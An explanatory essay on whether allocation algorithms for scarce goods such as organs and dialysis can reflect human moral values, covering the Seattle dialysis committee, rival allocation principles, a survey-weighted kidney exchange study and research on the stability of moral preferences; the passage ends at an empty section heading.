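# Whether algorithms can be made to reflect human moral values when they allocate scarce goods

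## How values enter a decision about who gets what

Some goods are too scarce for everyone with a claim to them. Donor organs are the best-known case, but vaccines, intensive care beds and donated food can also run short. Someone then has to make an allocation decision, which is a choice of who receives the good. Hospitals, charities and public agencies make many of these decisions with the help of algorithms that score or rank candidates by a fixed procedure. Any such procedure contains judgements about whose claim counts for more, even if its designers didn't think of them as moral judgements. Computer scientists, doctors and philosophers disagree about where those judgements should come from and whether a computer can apply them in a way that people would accept as their own.

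Suppose a hospital has one donor liver and two patients who need it. Patient A is 30, can probably survive another year without a transplant and would live about 40 years with one. Patient B is 68, will die within two weeks without a transplant and would live about eight years with one. B has also waited two years longer and once gave a kidney to a stranger. Doctors can establish each of these facts, within some margin of error, and still not know who should get the liver. A would gain more years from it, but no further test can settle how many extra years would outweigh B's more urgent need.

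### The Seattle committee

In the early 1960s, a group of citizens in Seattle had to make choices of this kind without an algorithm. The scarce good was dialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood of a person whose kidneys have failed. Belding Scribner, a kidney specialist at the University of Washington, had devised a tube that let doctors connect the same patient to the machine repeatedly, which made a fatal illness treatable. According to Sanford's *What Scribner Wrought* (2010), the treatment centre that opened in January 1962 had three machines and could treat about nine patients.

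The county medical society appointed seven people to decide who would get a place: a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon. They served unpaid and anonymously. Alexander (1962) interviewed them for *Life* magazine and described how they worked. A board of physicians first removed the candidates it judged medically or psychiatrically unsuitable. The doctors also advised the committee to rule out children and anyone over 45. The members then ruled out everyone who lived outside Washington State, reasoning that the state's taxpayers had paid for the research. These rules raised a remaining candidate's chance from about one in 50 to about one in four. To choose among the rest, the members listed attributes, meaning facts about a candidate that may count in the decision. The list included age, sex, marital status, number of dependants, income,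 net worth, emotional stability, education and occupation. It had no weights, meaning numbers that set how much each attribute counts relative to the others.

Alexander reconstructed one meeting from the members' memories. Five candidates were competing for two places, and the doctor present asked the committee to treat all five as equally urgent. The housewife said that a chemist and an accountant had the best education, which mattered if the committee wanted the greatest service to society. In Sanford's account of the same meeting, the banker counted their success against them because both had provided for their families, so their deaths would not burden anyone. The surgeon took a businessman's church work as a sign of the character that the treatment demanded. The lawyer replied that it would also help him to endure a lingering death. The members chose the businessman, who had three children,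 and an aircraft worker with six. They passed over the chemist, the accountant and a woman from Walla Walla whose husband could not pay to move the family to Seattle. Members disagreed about whether the same attribute counted for or against a candidate, so agreeing on the list of attributes had settled rather little.

The legal scholars David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier, quoted by Sanford, criticised the committee in 1967 for measuring people by a "middle-class suburban value system" and wrote that the region was no place for "a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys". Ross (2012), in *God Panels and the History of Hemodialysis in America*, calls social worth the primary criterion and reports that bioethicists condemned it as discriminatory. The members were less sure of their standard than these criticisms suggest. The lawyer told Alexander that contribution to society should in theory decide,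 but he doubted that a symphony would outweigh a woman with six children. Christopher Blagg, a former director of the centre, defended the committee as unavoidable while money and machines were short. He estimated, in University of Washington Magazine's *UW dialysis innovation remains a life-saving loophole*, that it accepted 60 of the 80 medically suitable candidates it considered between 1962 and 1967.

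Such values would have entered the decision even without a committee. According to the *Harveian Oration 2025*, a lecture on the history of kidney medicine, a doctor associated with the early dialysis programme at London's Royal Free Hospital later said that the patients best suited to long-term treatment had a stable marriage, their own home, private transport and sufficient income.

The Seattle committee stopped selecting dialysis patients in 1971, when state support, insurance and donations could cover every suitable candidate. In 1972 Congress extended federal funding to dialysis patients across the country. Money cannot provide a liver or heart for every patient who needs one, so the search for a defensible standard continued.

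### The main principles

Sanders and Dukeminier did not know which selection method was best, but they thought any of the alternatives they had considered was better than comparing people's social worth case by case. *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009) examines eight principles under four values: treating people equally, favouring the worst-off, producing the greatest total benefit, and promoting or rewarding social usefulness. These principles lead to different choices about who should get the liver.

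| Principle | Value behind it | Who gets the liver | Verdict of Persad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Equal treatment | A or B, with equal chances | Include |
| First come, first served | Equal treatment | B, who has waited longer | Exclude |
| Sickest first | Priority to the worst-off | B, who will die sooner | Exclude |
| Youngest first | Priority to the worst-off | A, who has had less life | Include |
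| Most lives saved | Greatest benefit | No answer: one liver saves one life | Include |
| Most life-years saved | Greatest benefit | A, by 40 years to eight | Include |
| Future usefulness | Social usefulness | Neither, unless other lives depend on one of them | Include only in some public health emergencies |
| Reciprocity | Social usefulness | B, who once donated a kidney | Include only for irreplaceable people who have suffered serious losses |

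Not everyone accepts the arguments for the two exclusions. Persad and colleagues argue that queues favour people who are well informed, travel quickly and can join several waiting lists. They say that treating the sickest first ignores how much a patient will gain and assumes that the shortage will pass. If patient B gets a liver today because patient A can wait, A may be just as sick next year and have to compete with other patients for the next organ. Yet transplant systems in 2009 gave livers and hearts to the sickest first, and many people find that intuitively right.

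None of the remaining principles is enough alone. A lottery gives the same chance to someone who would gain 40 years and someone who would gain four months. A strict preference for the youngest would put a two-month-old ahead of a 20-year-old woman. Counting lives saved and counting life-years can also lead to different choices. Saving one 20-year-old who would live another 60 years gains more life-years than saving three 70-year-olds who would live ten each, but it saves one life instead of three. Persad and colleagues do not resolve that case.

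Their own proposal, the complete lives system, combines youngest first, prognosis, most lives saved and a lottery, with usefulness added only in emergencies. People between about 15 and 40 get the highest priority, so A would receive the liver. They answer the charge of discrimination against the old by arguing that everyone passes through every age, which is not true of race or sex. They describe the system as a framework, not an algorithm, and leave open exactly how much each principle should count. The public also seems to want a mixture. *Principles of justice in health care rationing* (Cookson and Dolan, 2000) discusses a study in which small groups considered a choice among four patients and appeared to support need, total benefit and equality together. Anyone who mixes principles has to decide how much each one counts, and has to express that decision as a number for an algorithm to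 use it.

### Prediction and valuation

Doctors or statisticians can predict, well or badly, how long B will live with a new liver, but how much those years should count against A's is a value judgment. Persad and colleagues stress this difference because people often try to settle allocation by appealing to "medical need" alone. They argue that no medical criterion for allocation is free of values, because biology determines a patient's prognosis but what to do about it is an ethical question.

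The Seattle doctors mixed medical predictions with value judgments. They predicted that patients over 45 would tend to develop other serious complications, so they made a rule that excluded all of them, including those who would have done well. Their advice on children combined real medical doubts, such as whether a child could grow on the diet, with the view that accepting children would mean rejecting parents. Persad and colleagues describe a later example, in which physicians wrongly report that a transplant would harm a patient when their real reason is that someone else would benefit more.

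The distinction matters for algorithms because a hospital can check a survival forecast against what happened to its patients, but it has no such record for checking a valuation. A more accurate forecast does not make the valuation any sounder.

### Where values enter an algorithm

Designers of an allocation algorithm make value judgements at five points at least.

- Eligibility: who may be a candidate at all. Seattle's residence rule removed the committee's very first candidate, a doctor's wife from a neighbouring state, before anyone had compared her with the others.
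- Attributes: which facts may count. One American state's protocol for remdesivir, a scarce Covid-19 drug, barred ability to pay, judgements of "social value" and age as a criterion in itself, as *Transparency, health equity, and strategies in state-based protocols for remdesivir allocation and use* documents. The last of these would also rule out youngest first.
- The objective: the quantity that the algorithm maximises, such as the number of transplants or the life-years gained. Where designers cannot measure what they care about, they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it.
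- Weights: how much each attribute or type of candidate counts. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, who built weights for a kidney exchange from survey answers, observe that committees often set such numbers ad hoc and by opaque methods.
- Constraints: limits that hold whatever the weights imply, for instance that no patient's priority may reduce the total number of transplants.

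A small calculation shows how much can hang on these choices. Let a composite score, a single number made by adding weighted attribute scores, decide between A and B. Urgency runs from 0 to 1, with B at 1 and A at 0.1. The designers turn life-years gained into a score by dividing by 40, which gives A 1 and B 0.2. If life-years get a weight of *w* and urgency gets the remaining 1 − *w*, then

score of A = *w* + 0.1(1 − *w*), and score of B = 0.2*w* + (1 − *w*).

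A gets the liver when *w* is above about 0.53. With *w* at 0.6, A scores 0.64 and B 0.52. If the designers had instead divided life-years by 80, perhaps because they took a full lifespan as the maximum, the same weights would give A 0.34 and B 0.46, and the liver would go to B. This seemingly minor choice of scale would change who lives, even though the patients and forecasts are the same.

### Rules, learning and mixtures of the two

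There are two broad ways to supply the values, and they can be combined. In a rule-based or "top-down" approach, people write down the objective and the weights. Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues (2023) point out in *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* that the result may be simple enough to work out on paper. This approach lets anyone see which values it contains, but agreeing on those values is difficult. Freedman and colleagues consider a more ambitious version, in which a computer applies a whole ethical theory to the facts. They find it hard to justify one theory when ethicists support so many, and add that such theories are too vague to implement.

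A learned or "bottom-up" approach starts from human choices. These may be past decisions or the results of elicitation, which is any procedure for getting people to state or show their values. A common form of elicitation is the pairwise comparison, in which a person chooses between two candidates. The designers then fit a preference model, a formula that predicts what the person or group would choose in new cases. If many people took part, the designers also need a method of aggregation to combine their judgements into one ranking or choice. Nobody has to agree on a theory beforehand, but a model that learns from past decisions will also learn the prejudices in them. A model trained on Seattle's records would favour churchgoers, because nothing in the records would mark that preference as a mistake.

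Researchers use the word "hybrid" for two different kinds of system. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues describe one in which machine learning predicts survival and a written rule sets how much survival counts, which keeps prediction and valuation separate. Freedman and colleagues use the word for a method that learns the weights from people's answers and puts them into an algorithm whose objective and constraints the researchers wrote. When Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues surveyed people in the United Kingdom in 2022, most supported using AI in liver allocation, but they were ambivalent about whether its values should come from the top down or the bottom up.

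### Reasons for using a computer

Freedman and colleagues give three reasons to let a computer make decisions with moral content. First, some decisions must be made too quickly to consult anybody, as when a self-driving car is about to crash. Second, each decision may be too minor to trouble a person with, even though together they matter a great deal morally, as with choosing which advertisements to show online. Third, some decisions require more computation than people can do by hand. A kidney exchange, for example, has to search for the best set of swaps among many patients whose willing donors do not match them.

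Speed can matter in hospitals too. *What if some patients are more “important” than others?*, a discussion of emergency care during the Covid-19 pandemic, notes that doctors must allocate ventilators within hours and sometimes minutes, while a large committee has traditionally needed far longer to meet and reach a majority. None of the three reasons applied to Seattle's committee. It had about 80 candidates in five years, each choice was important enough to deserve a meeting, and none required difficult computation.

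All three are reasons for letting a computer apply values. They give much less support to letting it choose them, because people can usually settle the weights in advance, without time pressure. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues add that an algorithm may decide more consistently and impartially than people do, though they say this needs to be shown by evidence. They also see an advantage in programming the algorithm, because its makers have to state their values and how they weigh them, which the Seattle members never had to do.

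### Four tests

The claim that an algorithm "reflects human values" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

The prediction test checks whether the algorithm correctly predicts a person's choices, rather than a patient's survival. Researchers can run it by holding back some of the person's answers and comparing the algorithm's predictions with them. The agreement test checks whether the algorithm's choices match those of most people, but it doesn't establish how reliable majorities are.

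The reflection test, which is harder to run, checks whether the algorithm matches what people would choose after getting the relevant information and thinking it over. Freedman and colleagues say that whoever sets priorities in a real exchange should be able to take expert advice, for example on the prognosis of a patient whose skin cancer is in remission. A quick survey answer may rest on a wrong guess about that prognosis. Gutteridge and Bosslet (2019), in *What Should We Learn From Early Hemodialysis Allocation About How We Should Be Using ECMO?*, draw a similar lesson from early dialysis for ECMO, a newer form of life support. They recommend deliberative democracy, in which people with a range of views consider the criteria together before anyone makes policy.

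A system passes the legitimacy test if the people affected accept it as fair. According to Persad and colleagues, this requires a system that resists corruption and that the public can understand, discuss and revise. *Use of the ‘Accountability for Reasonableness’ Approach to Improve Fairness in Accessing Dialysis in a Middle-Income Country* describes one example, the dialysis guidelines in South Africa's Western Cape. Patients, laypeople, lawyers and hospital managers helped to draft them, the public could see the methods, and patients could appeal. Persad and colleagues warn that a fair procedure cannot guarantee a just result.

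A model trained on the Seattle committee's decisions could have passed the prediction test but failed the legitimacy test. Looking back over the committee's first year, Alexander joked that a candidate would do well to father many children, throw away his money and fall ill when few others were competing. She had only a handful of choices to go on, but if the pattern was real, a model could easily have learned it and predicted the committee's next decision. It would still have failed the legitimacy test, because it would have reproduced a standard that the committee applied in private and that critics condemned once they learned of it.

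## Kidney exchange: turning survey answers into priority weights

The Seattle committee compared a handful of candidates at a time, but the organisers of a kidney exchange have to compare combinations of candidates, and a large exchange has too many for any committee to go through. A computer therefore does the matching, and somebody has to decide which patients it should put first when it can't match everyone. Freedman and colleagues tried to get those priorities from the public. They asked one group of people which attributes should count, turned a second group's choices into weights, used the weights in a matching algorithm and simulated the effects on patients.

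### How a kidney exchange works

A person with kidney failure may have a friend or relative who is willing to give a kidney but whose blood or tissue type makes the transplant impossible. If two patients are in this position and each one's donor is a match for the other patient, the donors can swap recipients. Doctors have arranged such exchanges since 2004, according to Freedman's (2017) thesis on the same experiments, *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Incorporate Human Values*.

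Blood type settles much of who can give to whom. A type O donor can give to anyone, a type A donor to A and AB patients, a type B donor to B and AB patients, and a type AB donor only to AB patients. Freedman and colleagues give an example with three pairs:

| Pair | Patient's blood type | Donor's blood type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | A |
| 2 | A | B |
| 3 | B | A |

Pairs 1 and 2 can swap, and so can pairs 2 and 3. But donor 2 can give only one kidney, so only one of the swaps can happen. Patient 2 gets a kidney either way, and either patient 1 or patient 3 goes without. Both swaps produce two transplants, so if an algorithm counts only transplants, its choice between them will depend on details of the software. If patient 1 is 30 and patient 3 is 70, some people would say their ages should decide.

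A swap can also run in a longer cycle, in which each donor gives to the next patient and the last donor gives to the first. Exchanges usually limit cycles to two, three or four pairs. Surgeons have to do all the transplants in a cycle at the same time, because otherwise a donor could back out once their own patient had a kidney. Many exchanges also use chains, which start with an altruistic donor who isn't paired with a patient.

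### The matching problem as an integer program

Researchers write the matching problem as an integer program, which is a set of yes-or-no choices with a quantity to maximise and limits to respect. The computer considers every cycle *c* that the length limit allows (chains work in the same way). It sets *x*(*c*) to 1 if the exchange should carry out the cycle and to 0 if not. If *n*(*c*) is the number of transplants in the cycle, the program is:

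maximise the sum of *n*(*c*) · *x*(*c*) over all cycles,

provided that, for every pair, the sum of *x*(*c*) over the cycles containing that pair is at most 1.

The second line stops any donor from giving two kidneys. In the three-pair example there are two cycles, *a* (pairs 1 and 2) and *b* (pairs 2 and 3). The program maximises 2*x*(*a*) + 2*x*(*b*), and because pair 2 is in both cycles, *x*(*a*) + *x*(*b*) can't exceed 1. The maximum is 2, and choosing either cycle reaches it.

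Anyone can solve this case by looking at it. But once an exchange allows cycles of three pairs, the general problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. Exchanges use specialised software that usually finds the best answer without checking every combination.

Organisers can also give each transplant a weight and maximise the total weight instead of the number of transplants. In the US-wide exchange run by the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the weights depend on many factors chosen by a committee, including which hospital registered the pair and whether the patient once donated an organ. Freedman and colleagues wanted to see whether survey answers could supply such weights instead.

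### Choosing attributes by survey

In the first survey, the researchers asked 100 people in the United States which facts about a patient should count at all. They recruited the participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid them $0.85 each. Each participant imagined that a country was writing a new policy for its kidney waiting list, then named four attributes that the policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not to.

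Two researchers sorted the answers into categories and kept eight. They dropped attributes that the UNOS algorithm already used, such as medical compatibility, and any category with more answers against it than for it. For example, most participants did not accept race as a reason for priority.

| Category | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health behaviour, such as diet and drug use | 53 | 5 |
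| General health apart from the kidneys | 44 | 9 |
| Dependants | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |
| Expected future life | 8 | 1 |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 |
| Attitude | 6 | 0 |

The researchers kept the top three because support fell sharply after the third, from 44 answers to 18. That cut-off removed dependants and contribution to society, two of the attributes the Seattle committee had argued over. The public doesn't necessarily reject them, since more of the answers that mentioned them were for than against, and most participants mentioned neither. Freedman and colleagues point out that people answer an open question with what comes to mind. They suggest that 30 participants might have accepted criminal record as a criterion if asked about it directly.

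The 80 answers for age need similar caution. The survey used age as its example answer in the questions about what ought and ought not to count. The researchers chose it because people often gave it in informal trials and because existing policy already took some account of age. They concede that the example probably raised the figure.

### Comparing eight patients

For the second survey, the researchers gave each of the three attributes two possible values. A patient was either 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. This produced eight profiles, which can be paired in 28 ways.

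A new group of 289 Mechanical Turk workers each judged all 28 pairs in random order, which gave 8,092 comparisons. For each pair, they imagined that only one kidney was available and chose which patient should receive it. According to the instructions in Freedman's thesis, both patients had joined the waiting list at the same time and came from the same neighbourhood, so that nobody would decide on those grounds. Half of the participants saw each pair in reverse order on the screen, which made almost no difference to the results.

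| Profile | Age | Drinking | Other health | Chosen | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Rare | Healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 3 | 30 | Rare | Cancer | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 2 | 30 | Frequent | Healthy | 63.2% | 0.103 |
| 5 | 70 | Rare | Healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 4 | 30 | Frequent | Cancer | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 7 | 70 | Rare | Cancer | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 6 | 70 | Frequent | Healthy | 23.6% | 0.011 |
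| 8 | 70 | Frequent | Cancer | 6.4% | 0.003 |

The "chosen" column gives the share of its comparisons that each profile won. The last column gives the score that the researchers calculated from the votes and later used as the patient's weight.

The thesis reports the votes for every pair. In all 16 pairs of a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old, the majority chose the younger patient. When the patients were the same age, the majority chose the lighter drinker, and when they also drank the same amount, it chose the one without cancer. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that many language models given the same profiles prioritized light drinking over youth.

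The size of the majority varied widely. When a young heavy drinker with cancer competed with an old heavy drinker with cancer, 267 of the 289 participants chose the younger one. When the same young patient competed with a 70-year-old who rarely drank and was otherwise healthy, the vote was 151 to 138. Fourteen people gave the kidney to profile 8 rather than profile 1, although profile 8 looks worse in every respect. They may have had a reason or clicked without reading. The survey presented each pair to each person only once, so its results don't show which. It also had no option for people who thought both patients had equal claims.

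### From votes to scores

To turn the votes into weights, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that treats each comparison as a contest between two players. Each profile *i* has a score *s*(*i*), and the model assumes that

probability that a participant chooses *i* over *j* = *s*(*i*) / (*s*(*i*) + *s*(*j*)).

The computer finds the scores that make the observed votes most likely. Freedman and colleagues illustrate this with three imaginary patients, *a*, *b* and *c*, and 100 votes on each pair. Patient *a* beats *b* by 63 votes to 37 and beats *c* by 72 to 28, and *b* beats *c* by 58 to 42. The best-fitting scores are 1.00 for *a*, 0.57 for *b* and 0.40 for *c*.

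These scores give *a* a probability of 1.00 / 1.57, or about 0.64, of beating *b*. The other two predictions are 0.71 and 0.59. Only the ratios between scores matter, so one score can be fixed at 1.00, which leaves two free numbers to fit three results. As a result, none of the predictions exactly matches the votes. If the scores of *b* and *c* were set to match their results against *a* exactly, the model would predict that *b* beats *c* about 60 times in 100, not 58. The fitted scores spread the error over all three pairs.

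A score therefore describes how people vote, not how much a life is worth. Profile 1 has a score about four times that of profile 3, so the model predicts that about four in five participants will choose profile 1 over profile 3. Freedman and colleagues warn that this does not make saving the first patient four times as important. A nearly unanimous vote can reflect a small difference that everyone notices.

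### Where the scores and the votes disagree

The scores reproduce the majority's choice in 27 of the 28 pairs. The exception is the choice between profile 4, the young heavy drinker with cancer, and profile 5, the healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank. Profile 5 has nearly twice the score of profile 4, so the model implies that 66% of participants would choose it, but only 48% did.

Profile 5 scored higher than profile 4, despite losing to it directly, because of the other profiles in the survey. When every participant judges every pair, Bradley-Terry scores always follow the order of total wins. Profile 5 easily beat three patients who were no better than it on any attribute (profiles 6, 7 and 8). Profile 4 had only one such opponent, and it was also compared with three young patients who were at least as good on every attribute. Profile 5 therefore won more comparisons overall. A different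 set of opponents could have reversed the order of the two patients.

A lead of 13 votes could be chance, and another 289 people might have favoured profile 5. The gap between 66% and 48% is much too large to be chance, so a single scale of scores doesn't describe these answers very well. This may be because some participants put age first and others put drinking first. The study didn't run the prediction test on held-back answers, so it doesn't report how large such errors are in general.

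Freedman and colleagues also fitted a second version of the model, which calculates a profile's score from a separate weight for each of its three attributes. The published table seems to print these scores next to the wrong profiles, since they fit the model only when read in order from profile 1 to profile 8. In that order, being 70 multiplies a patient's score by about 0.09, heavy drinking by 0.13 and skin cancer by 0.29. The simulations instead used the separate scores for each profile, so this mistake did not affect them.

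### Why the weights only break ties

Freedman and colleagues decided against maximising the sum of the scores, though that would be the simplest way to use them. A second example from their paper shows why this choice matters. Four pairs are waiting, and the exchange can carry out either a two-way swap or a three-way cycle. One patient receives a kidney either way. The swap would save one further patient, and the cycle would save two.

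Suppose that the single patient has profile 1 and the two others have profile 3. Maximising the sum of the scores would favour the two-way swap, because 1.000 is more than 0.236 + 0.236. One person would live and two would remain without a kidney. With these scores, a single patient with profile 1 would count for more than 300 patients with profile 8. Every survey question was about one kidney and two people, so the votes contain no information about whether one patient should come before two.

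The researchers therefore run two optimisations. The first is the standard program, which ignores the profiles and finds the largest possible number of transplants, *Q*. The second program uses the scores but may only consider solutions with at least *Q* transplants. If *W*(*c*) is the sum of the scores of the patients in cycle *c*, it is:

maximise the sum of *W*(*c*) · *x*(*c*) over all cycles,

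provided that no pair is in more than one chosen cycle, and that the sum of *n*(*c*) · *x*(*c*) is at least *Q*.

In the four-pair example, *Q* is 3, which rules out the two-way swap regardless of the patients' characteristics. In the three-pair example, *Q* is 2, so both swaps remain available. If patient 1 has profile 1 and patient 3 has profile 8, the second program chooses the swap that includes patient 1. Patient 2 adds the same amount to both totals, so does not affect the choice.

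This limit protects patients against badly chosen weights, because no weight can reduce the number of transplants in a round of matching. It is also a moral judgement that the researchers made. Freedman writes in the thesis that many people would rather save 99 otherwise healthy children than 100 elderly and sick adults. If she is right, an algorithm that always puts the number of transplants first departs from those people's values. She suggests that a later survey could ask about groups of different sizes, and that the answers could justify removing the limit.

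### What the simulations found

Freedman and colleagues tested the weights on a simulated exchange. They modelled it on the UNOS pool where they had the data and on the general US population where they didn't. Each simulated day, some pairs joined, some left, and the algorithm matched those it could. Half of the planned transplants fell through, to imitate the last-minute medical and practical problems of real exchanges. They simulated five years 20 times with the standard algorithm and 20 times with the new one.

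Both algorithms matched about 61.7% of the pairs, so in practice the priorities barely reduced the total number of transplants. The limit on the second program did not guarantee this result, because the choice of patients on one day changes who is still waiting on the next.

The priority weights made a large difference to who received kidneys. The standard algorithm matched about 62% of patients in every profile, while the weighted algorithm matched patients with profile 1 nearly twice as often as patients with profile 8. The weights only broke ties, but ties were common enough to produce this difference.

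The new algorithm mostly affected patients in pairs whose blood types already made them hard to match. A patient with type O blood can take a kidney only from a type O donor, and a donor with type AB blood can give only to a type AB patient. Pairs with either problem have few possible partners and often compete for the same one. Among these pairs, the favoured profiles did much better under the new algorithm and the others much worse. All other pairs found matches at roughly the same high rate under both algorithms, whatever the patient's age or drinking. An older patient who drank heavily could therefore lose a transplant because of the policy if the pair's blood types made matching difficult, but would otherwise be little affected. Freedman and colleagues take no position on whether this counts for or against using such priorities.

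In a third experiment, the researchers tested how much the exact scores mattered. They kept the order of the profiles but replaced the scores with nearly equal ones, running from 1 for profile 1 down to 0.993 for profile 8 in steps of 0.001. The results barely changed. If two solutions differ in only one patient, the one with the higher-ranked patient wins, whether the gap is 0.9 or 0.001. The size of the gap matters only when the solutions differ in several patients. For instance, a pair of patients with profiles 1 and 8 beats two patients with profile 3 under the original scores but loses to them under the nearly equal ones. Such cases were presumably rare in the simulated pool.

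This makes it much less worrying that the scores measure agreement rather than importance, as long as they only break ties. It also makes it more important to get the order right. The votes and the scores rank profiles 4 and 5 differently, and the order chosen would decide who gets the kidney whenever two such patients compete for one place.

### What the answers can and cannot support

The judges were people who happened to do paid tasks online. The paper calls them very diverse, citing their range of ages, political views and education. Freedman's thesis is more critical of the sample because almost half were between 26 and 35 and almost three-quarters were white. They spent an average of seven minutes on the second survey, or at most 15 seconds per choice. They had no medical advice, so their answers are weak evidence for the reflection test, which concerns what people would choose once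 informed.

They also answered a question about a waiting list, where a kidney becomes available and two strangers have an equal claim to it. In an exchange, every patient brings a donor whose kidney benefits other patients. A participant who would give a stranger's kidney to the younger patient might think that people who bring a kidney to the pool should all have the same chance, but the survey had no question about this.

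Each attribute had only two values, so the results don't cover a 50-year-old or someone who has two drinks a day. The finding that age counts for more than drinking also depends on the values chosen, because the researchers compared people 40 years apart. If they had compared a 50-year-old with a 55-year-old, drinking might well have counted for more. They similarly note that a different drinking habit or a different illness could have changed the order of drinking and general health.

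Drinking is also hard to interpret. The researchers used it to represent behaviour that people can control, but they describe it as only "potentially" controllable, and a person who is dependent on alcohol may have had little choice. Participants could have given heavy drinkers lower priority because they blamed them for their illness, or because they expected the new kidney to fail sooner. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study on kidney allocation, found both kinds of reasoning: some participants favoured whoever would gain most, and some held past irresponsible conduct against a patient. Only blame is a pure value judgement, so if doctors showed that former heavy drinkers do as well as anyone after a transplant, people who had been thinking about survival should change their answers, but people who had been assigning blame need not. The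 weight would stay the same either way, because the model records people's choices and not their reasons.

The same is true of age. A participant could favour the 30-year-old to save more years of life, or because the 70-year-old has already had a long life. These two principles would favour different patients if the younger one had only a short time to live.

### One set of weights or many

A single set of scores also hides disagreement. An algorithm that uses them will prefer profile 1 to profile 2 in every tie, although 11 of the 289 participants chose profile 2. In a close case such as profile 4 against profile 5, it overrides about half of the participants. Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, tried to correct this by using the same answers to estimate how the importance of each attribute varies across the population. Whenever a new pair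 enters the simulated exchange, her algorithm draws one set of weights at random from that range and uses it to rank the patients who could receive that donor's kidney. Unusual views therefore shape a few matches, though common views shape most of them.

She measured success by the rank of each matched patient, from 1 to 8, according to the set of weights drawn for the donor. The median rank was 3.24 for her algorithm, 3.66 for the single set of scores and 4.06 for an algorithm without priorities. All three matched about 62% of patients. Her algorithm maximises the weights from which the ranks are calculated, so it was almost bound to do best, which makes the improvement less impressive. The more solid result is that an exchange can give minority views some influence without losing transplants. However, two patients with the same profile may be ranked differently because of a random draw,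 and a patient who lost out that way might reasonably object.

### Whether anyone should use the weights

Freedman and colleagues present their study as a proof of concept and do not recommend using its weights in a real exchange. They say a serious version would need more values for each attribute, expert advice for those making the judgements, and a say for patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff. They don't know the right mix of people, and they note that medical training does not obviously help anyone judge how much it should matter that a patient has small children. They also accept that leaving race out of the profiles does not rule out subtler forms of bias. The thesis goes further and states that morality "is not determined by popular vote", so it proposes that policy-makers review the results of the public's answers.

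They do claim that there is no fundamental technical obstacle, and their results support this. The second optimisation works, loses almost no transplants, and could take its weights from any source. However, there is no sign that a kidney exchange has since adopted weights elicited from the public. In her June 2020 follow-up, Freedman still described the US national exchange's priorities as set ad hoc by a committee.

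## Kidney judgements: whether people's answers are stable and simple enough to learn

Freedman and colleagues asked each participant about each pair of patients once, offered no way to decline, and summarised everyone's answers in one score per profile. This works only if people would answer in much the same way on another day, combine attributes roughly as the formula does, and really prefer one patient whenever a survey makes them choose. Several of the same researchers have tested these assumptions, again with imaginary kidney patients. Their results show a limit to how well any model can do on the prediction test, and leave some doubt about what a model has learned when it does well.

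### Asking the same question again

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people the same questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, six of which appeared in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the attributes and the positions of the two patients to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise. They ran two studies with different attributes, and analysed 19 people in the first and 52 in the second.

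The researchers measured response instability, which is how often a person answers the same question differently when asked again. For each repeated pair of patients, they counted how often a participant chose the patient he or she usually passed over. Someone who chose the same patient eight times out of ten had an instability of 20%.

On easy pairs, where nearly everyone agreed, participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. On the three hard pairs in the second study, they did so between 86% and 88% of the time. In one of these, an underweight patient would gain ten years from the kidney, had one elderly dependant and had waited five years. The other patient was obese, would gain 20 years, had no dependants and had waited three years. Answers favoured the first patient by 53% to 47%, and participants departed from their usual answer about 14% of the time. Only five of the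 52 participants gave the same answer every time to all six pairs. Misclicks don't seem to explain this, because the second study asked people to confirm each choice and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise on a larger scale. They described patients by eight attributes: dependants, life-years gained, drinking, past violent crimes, obesity, expected working hours, years on the waiting list and the chance of rejecting the organ. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions, which were about two days apart on average. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. In the two simplest pairs, one attribute favoured one patient and seven favoured the other, while in the two hardest the attributes were split four to four.

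Participants changed their answers between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair, and were more stable on the two simplest pairs. These figures are close to those of Boerstler and colleagues, despite the different sample and attributes. They may be somewhat too low, because people who persist through several sessions and pass every attention check are probably more careful than average. The measure also understates instability among undecided people, because it defines a person's usual answer after the fact. Someone who flipped a coin at each of six showings would appear to change their answer about 34% of the time on average, rather than 50%.

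### The ceiling on prediction

Suppose a woman has a settled answer to a hard question but, at random, gives the other answer 15% of the time. If researchers ask her twice, she gives her settled answer both times with probability 0.85 × 0.85, or 72.25%, and the other answer both times with probability 0.15 × 0.15, or 2.25%. Her two answers therefore match only 74.5% of the time. A model that always predicts her settled answer will be right 85% of the time, and no model, however complex, can do better.

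Asking someone the same question several times helps reveal her settled answer. A single answer matches it 85% of the time, the majority of three answers about 94% and the majority of five about 97%.

Averaging over many people also reduces the problem. If 60% of a population favour patient A and everyone departs from their settled answer 15% of the time, A will still win, with 57% of the votes. But A can lose if the two camps are not equally unstable. If 55% favour A but depart from that answer 20% of the time, while the 45% who favour B do so only 5% of the time, A will get about 46% of the votes. Boerstler and colleagues say that instability makes it hard to be certain which patient people preferred in the pair that split 53 to 47. The same doubt applies to the closest votes in the kidney exchange survey.

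### Comparing models from different days

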